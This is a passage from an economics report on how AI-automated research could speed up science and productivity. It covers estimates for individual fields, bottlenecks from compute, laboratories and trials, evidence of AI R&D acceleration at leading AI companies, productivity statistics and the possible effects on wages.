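Benjamin Jones bases the elasticity of 0.5 partly on a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimates were below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. However, the study compared the contributions of different people, so it is only indirect evidence on how well machines can replace them. Under Amdahl's law, a closer analogy from computer science, a program runs at most twice as fast if half of its running time cannot be shortened. Similarly,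 AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, improved enormously on earlier methods, but drug design as a whole has not sped up nearly as much.

The list of research tasks can also change. The economist Bronwyn Hall, who commented on the paper, notes that computers transformed parts of particle physics while people continued to do much of the important work. New tools often create new tasks, such as deciding which of a million results to examine more closely. If AI also creates new tasks for people, their share of research could fall more slowly than we would expect from a list of today's tasks.

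### Estimates for individual fields

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which Benjamin Jones wrote with Johannes Hermle, Lukas Althoff and others, applies similar reasoning to particular fields. It uses data from 207,049 research sessions with Anthropic's AI system Claude in August and September 2026, according to Park's Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). A language model assigned each session to one of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields. The researchers compared how often scientists used Claude for a task with how much time they normally spent on it, and surveyed 528 scientists.

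Scientists mostly used Claude for desk work. Data gathering takes up 28.6% of research time but accounted for 11.5% of sessions with the general version of Claude, while writing takes up 16% of time and accounted for 32% of sessions. A language model also compared tasks in pairs to rank them by how well AI could do them. Scientists used Claude two to four times as much on the highest-ranked fifth of tasks as the time spent on those tasks would suggest, and hardly used it on the lowest fifth, which includes most physical work.

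The study turns these rankings into three scenarios. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the detailed results.

| What AI does | Computer science and statistics | Laboratory sciences |
|---|---|---|
| All it can do today, if every scientist used it fully | about 2 times the output | 1.4 times in chemistry |
| 75% of non-physical work | 7 to 8 times | 2 to 3 times |
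| All non-physical work | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

In the mildest scenario, AI takes over between 27% and 52% of researchers' hours, with a median of 38%. Scientists still have to do the rest, so output rises by less than AI's speed would suggest. It rises least in art and anthropology, by a factor of about 1.35. Little of that work is physical, but much of it depends on interpretation, which is hard to train AI to do well because there is often no agreed right answer.

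The maximum of about 16 comes from assuming that an AI agent costs $30 an hour and takes 0.2 hours to do an hour of a researcher's work, so it does $95 worth of human work for $6. If AI cost half as much, the maximum would double to about 32.

Cheaper AI would do much less for laboratory sciences, where physical work takes up about 40% of research hours. With an elasticity of 0.5, Benjamin Jones's formula gives such a field a 3.3-fold speed-up at the study's prices, consistent with the reported range. Halving the cost of AI would raise this to 3.9, and even free, unlimited AI would raise it only to 6.25.

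The study presents these figures as scenarios rather than forecasts, and they depend heavily on the judgement of language models. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, the model that sorted the sessions chose the right field 83% of the time but the right task only 69% of the time. Anthropic was also studying its own product. The calculation leaves out the estimated 63% of scientists' time that goes on teaching, reviewing and other non-research work. If every statistician produced 16 times as many results, somebody would still have to check them and decide which to use. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that academic scientists followed up about a third of their requests to ChatGPT, for example to have an answer clarified, checked or revised.

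In the Anthropic survey, 38% of scientists said AI already matched top researchers at data analysis, and 94% expected it to do so by 2030. About 40% expected AI to carry out entire research projects without human direction by 2030, and 64% expected this by 2035. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), the respondents were active AI users, so they may be more optimistic than scientists in general.

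### Computing power in AI research

Benjamin Jones gives software design as an example of a field where thinking accounts for nearly all the work. AI research is less suited to full automation than that example suggests, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 billion on computing for research in 2024 and $700 million on salaries.

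This matters most for the idea that better software alone could cause an explosion. The earlier calculation of returns to software with a fixed supply of chips assumed an elasticity of 1 between researchers and computing power. Suppose the two are equally important at first and AI makes researchers 1,000 times as plentiful. Research then becomes about 32 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and about 330 times as fast at 2.6, but only about twice as fast at 0.5.

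Two researchers tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They measured how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as pay rose relative to the rental price of chips, because a company that can easily replace one input with another will buy much more of whichever becomes cheaper.

The first version of the calculation gives an elasticity of substitution between computing and staff of 2.58. Computing became much cheaper while pay changed little. If the companies had been unable to replace staff with computing, they would have had to spend a growing share of their budgets on staff to keep the two in proportion. That share did not grow, which suggests that computing and staff are good substitutes.

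The second version counts experiments instead of calculations. As AI models grew, an experiment on a model close to the largest size needed more computing power, so its price rose even though the price of each calculation fell. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as they would if they had no good alternative. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this economic model, but zero is well within the margin of error. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

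The two versions therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same purchases. The first assumes that researchers need a certain amount of computing power, while the second assumes they need a certain number of experiments on nearly full-sized models. The two researchers lean towards the second. They argue that if the first were right, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result, but doing so reversed it.

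Neither estimate is reliable, however. Companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so the calculation assumes that it was always the same multiple of the computing power they used to train their models, based on a single figure for OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that each company could always run the same number of near-full-sized experiments. Salaries and chip rental prices may also misstate what an extra researcher or chip costs, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares and get some of their chips through partnerships with investors.

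Even if large experiments are essential today, AI might reduce the need for them. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand tests for the price of one. A single such improvement would only postpone a shortage of computing power, but AI that kept learning more from ever smaller experiments could avoid it. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* forecasts that computing power will limit automated researchers until they are better than the best people at predicting which experiments will work.

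If computing power turns out to be a strong bottleneck, growth could still explode, but only after new chips and the factories to make them are built, which takes much longer than updating software.

### Laboratories, trials and approvals

In most of biology and medicine, other parts of research take longer than thinking. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months after applying, if the application succeeds at all, and that recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Using a computer to analyse one batch of cells quickly also does not make the next batch grow faster.

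Engineers used to need months to design a small protein that would attach to a particular target, as many drugs do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude can now design such proteins, but two outside companies had to make and test them, which still takes weeks. More generally, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

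Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and another seven to test on patients and get approved. If AI cut the discovery stage to a month, the drug would still take just over seven years, which would help patients but would not be an explosion in productivity.

A long wait for each drug does not by itself limit how many new drugs reach patients each year. If AI found ten times as many promising compounds and companies tested them all at once, ten times as many drugs could arrive each year after the first seven years. But this would require about ten times as many trial participants, doctors and hospital beds. Waiting matters more when each discovery depends on the last, because the delays add up.

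AI could also make trials more productive by choosing compounds that are more likely to succeed. If one compound in ten succeeds now and AI raised that to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. Some of the delay also depends on policy. In 2020, companies developed Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year by overlapping stages of testing that normally follow one another, while governments paid for production in advance and regulators reviewed results as they came in. The disease was also spreading fast, so trials could quickly show whether a vaccine worked. A trial of a drug to slow dementia would still have to follow patients for years.

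New materials face similar delays. A laboratory may be able to make a sample of a new alloy in a day, but an aircraft manufacturer needs to know how it will behave after years of heat and vibration. Engineers can speed up ageing by testing a sample under harsher conditions, but they then have to show that the results apply to normal use.

Robots could ease the shortage of laboratory workers by measuring out liquids and preparing samples all night, while AI chooses the next experiment as soon as the last one finishes. Suppose physical work takes up 40% of hours in a field, and robots take over half of that work at half the cost of people. By Benjamin Jones's formula, the speed-up from automating all the non-physical work would then rise from 3.3 to 4.1, or to 6.2 if the robots were as cheap as the AI. But robots would not make cells divide faster or patients recover sooner.

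Simulation could avoid some of that waiting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes "virtual cell" models, which aim to predict how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes without a laboratory experiment. Their predictions still need experimental checks, but they could reduce the number of experiments. If a simulation let a laboratory discard nine out of ten compounds without losing any good ones, the laboratory would need only a tenth as many experiments for each success. Such a simulation would need to learn from a large amount of experimental data, especially about poorly understood diseases.

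### Measuring the bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones proposes testing AI on whole research projects, divided into small tasks. Researchers would measure whether AI could do each task reliably and at what cost compared with a person. One existing test, PaperBench, divides the work of reproducing the results of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI system at the time of Jones's paper could do 21% of them.

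An average score on such a test can overstate how often a system would complete a whole project. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the project only 35% of the time. Researchers therefore also need to measure how much one weak step holds back the whole project, by improving only some steps and observing how much faster the project goes.

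The experiment suggested earlier, in which AI research teams of different sizes get different amounts of computing power, would also show how easily researchers can replace computing power. Elasticities of 2.6 and 0.5 imply such different speed-ups that even a rough result could be enough to distinguish them. The experiment would have to include the largest models, because that is where the two estimates from company spending differ.

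In laboratory sciences, funders could randomly assign research groups to receive better AI, robots, both or neither. If AI and robots together achieved far more than the sum of their separate effects, physical work would be a serious bottleneck. The funders should record how long each project spent waiting for equipment, participants or permission, because faster analysis is worth little to a group that is waiting for something else. They should also follow the projects to a tested drug or a usable material rather than stop at a published paper, although for drugs this could take a decade.

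## What AI has done to research output and productivity so far

By late 2026, AI had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's maintainers certified it the next day. OpenAI's models have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid motion. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

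However, a proof does not raise GDP by itself, and a program raises it only once people use it. The measured effect of AI shrinks as the measure broadens from individual researchers' work to the whole economy, and economists can barely detect it in the national accounts.

### Scientists and programmers

In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 637 British and American scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, part of the time saved only adds to the backlog. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, likewise treats checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science.

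Software projects keep a record of every change, which allows better measurement than surveys do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But developers told to produce more can partly comply by splitting their work into smaller changes.

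Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. This is roughly what we would expect from the weak-link argument, because somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and fix what breaks. If coding makes up 36% of the work of producing a release and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, then 180% more coding leads to 30% more releases.

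Scientific papers show a similar gap between activity and results. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, with data that now run from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But as a group, papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other papers, and scientists who built on them engaged with each other's work 22% less.

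Productive scientists may simply adopt AI sooner. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison cannot rule out differences in ambition or funding. Most of their data also predate systems such as ChatGPT. The narrowing of research topics came mainly from scientists moving towards topics with plenty of data. If automated researchers crowd into the same topics, they will duplicate more of each other's work and increase the parallelisation penalty.

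In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) analysed papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post their work. The number of papers per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because teams had grown. If two pairs of authors each write one paper a year and then put all four names on both papers, every author's count doubles although there are still only two papers. Brand found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper and no fall in the error rate of theorems.

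### The rate of discovery

Counting discoveries avoids some of these problems. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares the pace of public discoveries before and after January 2026 in several fields. The clearest change was in computer security. Researchers reported 9 security flaws in cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, in all of 2025 and 36 in less than half of 2026. In OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 to 39 in a little over seven months, and AI found at least 18 of those.

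Not all of these flaws matter much. Newly reported flaws across all software rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose by only 10%. Attackers may still exploit the rest, since exploitation often comes months or years later.

The number of new combinatorics papers on arXiv each month roughly doubled between January and July 2026. Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, METR thought actual mathematical results were probably accelerating, but that this was hard to measure.

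METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, but one of them, matrix multiplication, has since advanced abruptly. Between 2010 and 2024 mathematicians lowered its exponent, which describes how quickly the work grows for very large matrices, by just 0.0024, to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowers it to 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can do better (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). However, a lower exponent does not necessarily make it faster to multiply matrices of the sizes people use in practice.

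Another of the seven, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, is closer to real AI research. By August, AI had made five contributions, which accounted for a small part of the overall progress. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human labour. In preliminary tests, AI agents were cheaper than people only for budgets below a threshold somewhere between $0 and $3,000. At the top of that range, the budget would pay for about one 1% improvement by people.

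AI has sped up the search for security flaws much more than the search for better algorithms, possibly because companies have spent heavily on finding flaws. Secrecy may also explain the difference, since a company that discovers a cheaper way to train AI has good reason not to publish it. The most important evidence on automated research may therefore be inside the AI companies.

### Inside the AI companies

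By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the staff. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. Experiments per researcher reached a record, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

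These agent-days are not equivalent to human days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Even if an agent-day were as productive as a human day, so that research labour had quadrupled, research would speed up by less than a factor of four. If labour and computing power are equally important and computing power is fixed, research would go about 2 times as fast with an elasticity of substitution between them of 1, and 1.6 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5.

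Between August and October 2026, a small outside team from METR studied the pace of progress at Anthropic more directly. It spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's assessment that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On those figures, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raised that pace by two-thirds.

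The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers also cannot check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In August Anthropic publicly estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in a confidential version was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research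 with its July models.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation of the acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that work through a problem in many steps. AI agents were not yet good enough to have helped much. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was about the same size, so it could be the delayed result of the same training method. METR's team also thought that other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, so the disagreement is over how much AI has contributed since.

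AI can make researchers faster long before it can replace them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports early test results indicating that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

### The sudden improvement in OpenAI's base models

Another piece of evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

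OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times.

OpenAI's models have not necessarily become useful seven times as fast. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on a broad index of capabilities and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 137, less than o1. The index shows no acceleration in 2026 to match the one in loss.

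Some of the 2026 break may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. The 2024 change came too early to explain the break, but it could have hidden some earlier progress and so made the break look larger.

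If the acceleration is real, it has several possible causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the recent pace is mostly catching up and should slow once the backlog is gone.

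More spending and more help from AI would also lower the loss, but their effects are hard to separate because a company whose budget grows buys more chips, hires more people and runs more AI agents in the same year. Each of these could have contributed to the break in February, and we can't tell from one break at one company how much each did. Better data may matter too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times.

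Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published in December, show a much smaller change, though they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.02 a year. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225, which implies that the rate has about doubled since April. The lowest loss among released models is 0.237, for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If we count only released models, the rate since April is therefore about the same as before. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, a common regulatory threshold, so they did not reach the frontier through enormous training runs. But Anthropic also uses a lot of computing power to run experiments and produce training data.

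Growth in computing power can also distort estimates of software progress because some new methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. If a company discovers the method and then buys a thousand times as much computing power, it will record a fourfold gain from software, most of which it would have missed without the extra computing power. Estimates of the returns to software research would then be too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips.

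Davidson thinks this bias is small, because companies probably compare each model with one from only a few months or a year earlier. They could remove it by training their 2026 algorithms with the computing power they used in 2025. This test would not show whether people or AI had found the new algorithms. A company could learn that by giving some research teams less access to AI agents and seeing how much they fell behind.

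### What the productivity statistics show

TFP growth has not accelerated in the official American statistics, and the 0.8% recorded for 2025 was slightly below the long-run average. Output per hour has grown faster, but partly because workers have more equipment.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity growth so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Most firms use AI little or not at all. The economists did most of their analysis in June, before the latest models appeared, and they think AI will likely have large and persistent effects eventually.

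The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco also publishes a quarterly TFP series, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Without this adjustment, a restaurant that serves more meals because all its tables are full would appear more productive, even though nobody has found a better way to cook. The adjustment is especially useful now because factories that make memory chips and other components are working at their limits to supply the boom in data centres.

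A real gain in research could easily go unnoticed in any of these series. If every researcher saved seven hours of a 40-hour week and spent them on more research, research effort would rise by 21%. If research caused all TFP growth and there were no parallelisation penalty, TFP growth would then rise from 0.9% to about 1.1% a year. Annual TFP growth often changes by more than that for no clear reason.

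### One formula, forecasts ten times apart

Economists have also tried to forecast the effect on TFP. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel predicted about 0.7. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that both forecasts come from the same formula:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour share

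If firms spend $10 of every $100 on certain tasks and AI makes those tasks 30% cheaper, they save $3, and the economy can produce about 3% more with the same resources.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
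| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The tenfold gap comes from several assumptions, which the formula multiplies together. The largest difference is in the share of tasks AI can affect. If Acemoglu had used 60% instead of 20%, the forecast would have been 0.2 points a year. The other inputs account for the remaining factor of about 3.5.

Korinek and colleagues use similar inputs for their three scenarios to 2030 and get 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year. Their most extreme scenario assumes that AI affects half of all tasks by value, that firms use it in 60% of cases, and that the savings are much larger than in either 2024 forecast. Both 2024 forecasts relied on evidence about much weaker AI systems, so Acemoglu's low figure is a poor guide to what current AI could do once firms use it widely.

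The formula measures the benefit of doing today's work more cheaply. It treats research as another expense, so it leaves out the benefits of new discoveries to everyone else. Researchers' pay is about 3% of GDP, so if AI made their work 27% cheaper, the formula would give a one-time gain of 0.8%.

But laboratories could do 37% more research on the same budgets. With returns to research of 0.32 and no parallelisation penalty, this would improve technology by about 3% after ten years and 11% eventually. The formula therefore misses most of the benefit of cheaper research even without an explosion. It is also poor for judging whether an explosion is possible, because it leaves out the feedback from better technology to further research.

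### Delays before ideas raise output

Even a major discovery takes time to affect TFP. A company first has to turn it into a product, and other firms then have to buy the product, train their staff and reorganise their work. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s, and it slowed again about a decade later.

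National accounts can make the early years of AI adoption look worse than they are. Suppose a hospital pays its staff to spend three months redesigning its records around an AI system. The accounts count those hours as labour but don't count the redesigned system as output, so measured productivity falls. Later, when the hospital treats more patients with the same staff, the accounts show the productivity gain but not the investment that led to it. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Data centres can have a similar effect because their chips count as capital once installed, but the models trained on them may not earn money until the following year.

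Advances in AI software come into use faster than advances in most other technologies. An AI company can use a better training method within weeks and sell the resulting model to millions of customers on the day it is ready. A new drug or alloy takes years longer because it needs so much testing. A rapid acceleration in AI research could therefore be well under way before it had much effect on the rest of the economy.

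### Early signs of an explosion

National TFP would be a late sign of an acceleration, and smaller accelerations would take longer to detect. If annual TFP growth typically differs from its average by one percentage point, economists would need about four years of data to be reasonably confident that average growth had risen by one point, and about a century for a rise of 0.2 points. A rise of ten points would be obvious within a year, but the economy would already be changing very quickly by then.

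Data on AI research itself could give an earlier warning. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration in AI progress in terms of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it. This measure also rises when companies buy more chips, so comparing software progress with the growth of staff, spending and computing power is a better way to look for signs of a self-sustaining process.

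A single jump in the pace of research is not enough to show whether the returns to research are above or below 1, because a sudden supply of AI researchers speeds up progress at first in either case. The doubling at Anthropic and the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss would look much the same in both cases during the first year. METR's team at Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, so data from 2027 should be much more informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates from the same assessment that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year, but this assumes the recent trend continues.

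Computer hardware has the largest weight in Davidson and colleagues' condition for an explosion, so it is also worth watching. If AI were speeding up chip research, the cost of a given amount of computing should fall faster than in the past. A shortage could hide this for a time, and Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has made memory chips more expensive. Until manufacturers catch up with demand, new chips' performance per unit of energy or silicon would be a more reliable measure than their prices.

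## What a productivity explosion would do to wages

If automated research made productivity explode, the effect on pay would depend mainly on whether people or machines produced the goods and services. Automation can raise output while lowering labour's share of income. Depending on the model, pay therefore grows as fast as technology, grows much more slowly, stays flat or falls while the economy booms.

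### If machines do only the research

In the simplest case, AI takes over all research but factories, shops and hospitals still need people. Trammell and Korinek approximate such an economy as

output ∝ technology × labour

Capital does not appear because it grows along with output. When technology doubles, each worker produces twice as much, the labour share stays roughly the same and pay doubles. In the earlier example, where AI multiplied research effort by 100 and little of it was wasted, pay after ten years would be three times what it would otherwise have been. If growth became hyperbolic, pay growth would too.

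Human researchers would be an exception, since they would have to find other work. But their pay is only about 3% of GDP, so their move into other jobs would hardly affect the average wage.

Pay can keep up only if the new technology makes workers more productive. If it only improved machines, output would soon reach a ceiling. With a labour share of 60% and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.5, even unlimited machines would raise output by only 67%. The labour share would rise towards 100%, because workers would be the only scarce input, and pay would level off at 2.8 times its starting level. Trammell and Korinek think technology is unlikely to improve only machines, because inventions that make scarce workers more productive are usually more profitable than those that improve plentiful machines.

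### If machines also do the work in production

Pay loses its close link with output once machines become good substitutes for people in production. In Trammell and Korinek's standard formula,

pay ∝ output^(1−ρ)

as long as all the growth comes from more or better machines and workers themselves become no more productive. The number ρ (rho) shows how easily machines replace people, and equals 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity of substitution. It is 0.5 at an elasticity of 2, and 1 when machines are perfect substitutes for people. The labour share changes in proportion to output^(−ρ).

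If machines raise output 100-fold and the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 2 (ρ = 0.5), pay rises tenfold and the labour share falls from 60% to 6%. At an elasticity of 10, pay rises by only 58%. With perfect substitution, pay does not rise and the labour share falls to 0.6%.

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as existing workers, wages do not change once the economy has built enough workplaces for everyone. If their skills differ, each group does what it is relatively good at and total pay for existing workers rises, although those whose skills are most like the immigrants' may earn less. A robot workforce with strengths even slightly different from people's would raise total human pay in the same way.

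The formula describes an economy in which machines are already good substitutes for workers. It does not cover the transition from today's economy, in which the elasticity of substitution is no higher than 1. Wages could rise or fall during that transition.

Rapid growth could also leave the labour share unchanged. Machines might become able to build more machines while people were still needed to produce what consumers buy, such as meals and haircuts. If the number of machines grew by 20% a year and capital had a weight of one-third in producing consumer goods, consumption and pay would both grow by about 6% a year and double roughly every 11 years. But the labour share stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in producing those goods is exactly 1, so Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case.

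### When workers lose their tools

So far pay has risen or stayed flat, because extra machines never made workers less productive. But machines can make workers less productive indirectly. A builder is productive partly because of cranes, drills and lorries, and investors will stop paying for these if they can earn more from robots.

Trammell and Korinek show this with an economy that can use its capital either as robots that work alone or as equipment for people. Investors divide their money so that both earn the same return. If robots become twice as productive, equipment must also earn twice as much, which happens only when there is much less of it. If equipment contributes a third of the value of what people produce, equipment per worker falls by about 65% and pay falls by 29%. Saving more does not raise pay, because the additional capital all goes into robots.

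Pay can still rise if people's own productivity grows fast enough for other reasons. In this example, it has to grow more than half as fast as robots improve. It has grown by about 2% a year in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. At that pace, pay would fall whenever robots improved by more than 4% a year.

Whether an explosion in technology raises wages therefore depends on what the technology improves. A discovery that made humans and robots equally more productive would raise wages, even if robots could do every job, while one that improved only robots could lower them. Economists can say little about which kind of discovery automated researchers would mostly make, but once machines can do all the work, investors have more reason to pay for better machines than for better human workers.

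### Scarce land and energy

Robots also compete with people for land, energy and minerals. If these have a constant share of income, pay in Trammell and Korinek's model rises only when the joint share of capital and labour is larger than ρ. The formula becomes

pay ∝ output^(1 − ρ ÷ joint share of capital and labour)

The table shows what happens to pay when machines raise output 100-fold.

| Elasticity between machines and people | No scarce resources | Resources receive 5% of income | Resources receive 20% |
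|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times | 8.9 times | 5.6 times |
| 5 | 2.5 times | 2.1 times | unchanged |
| 10 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | down 44% |
| Perfect substitutes | unchanged | down 22% | down 68% |

Resources earn less than 5% of income today, and at that share wages would fall only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers were above about 20. But wages could fall a long way if machines were nearly perfect substitutes for workers and resources took a large share of income.

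Matthew Barnett, who with Ege Erdil expects automated production to matter more than automated research, has argued that human wages could eventually fall below subsistence, the level needed for food and shelter. Under the formula, if machines are perfect substitutes for workers and resources receive 5% of income, output would have to grow about 500,000-fold to halve pay. It would have to grow 16-fold if the resource share were 20%, and only double if the share were 50%. For average pay to fall from $90,000 to $10,000, output would have to grow about 6,600-fold at a resource share of 20% but only ninefold at 50%.

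The case for wages below subsistence is therefore strongest if resources become much scarcer as the economy grows. That would happen if machines could not work without them, and the resource share would then keep rising towards 100%. But Trammell and Korinek point out that the resource share is not rising noticeably, and better technology may continue to reduce the land and energy needed for each product. Subsistence could also become more expensive if developers of data centres and solar farms outbid farmers for land.

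Even then, people who owned land or shares could avoid poverty despite low wages, because total income would still be growing. People with only their labour to sell would be most at risk.

In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) finds a similar threshold in a model without scarce land. Firms combine workers and AI with ordinary capital, and better AI raises wages unless it replaces labour too easily, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is above the threshold. The threshold is well above standard estimates of this elasticity, but most of those estimates describe machines that could do only part of a job, so they are weak evidence about AI that could do all of it.

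### Pay that rises and then falls

Automation could raise pay for decades and then lower it. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study how this might happen on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. The effect on pay then depends on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation. Capital accumulation raises pay by giving people more machines to work with, while automation can lower it by leaving fewer tasks that only people can do.

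In the following example, the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. Pay is shown as a multiple of what workers would earn if they did every task without machines. In one column, the machines can do four times as much work in total as the workforce, and in the other, 20 times as much.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Pay with 4 times the workforce's capacity | Pay with 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
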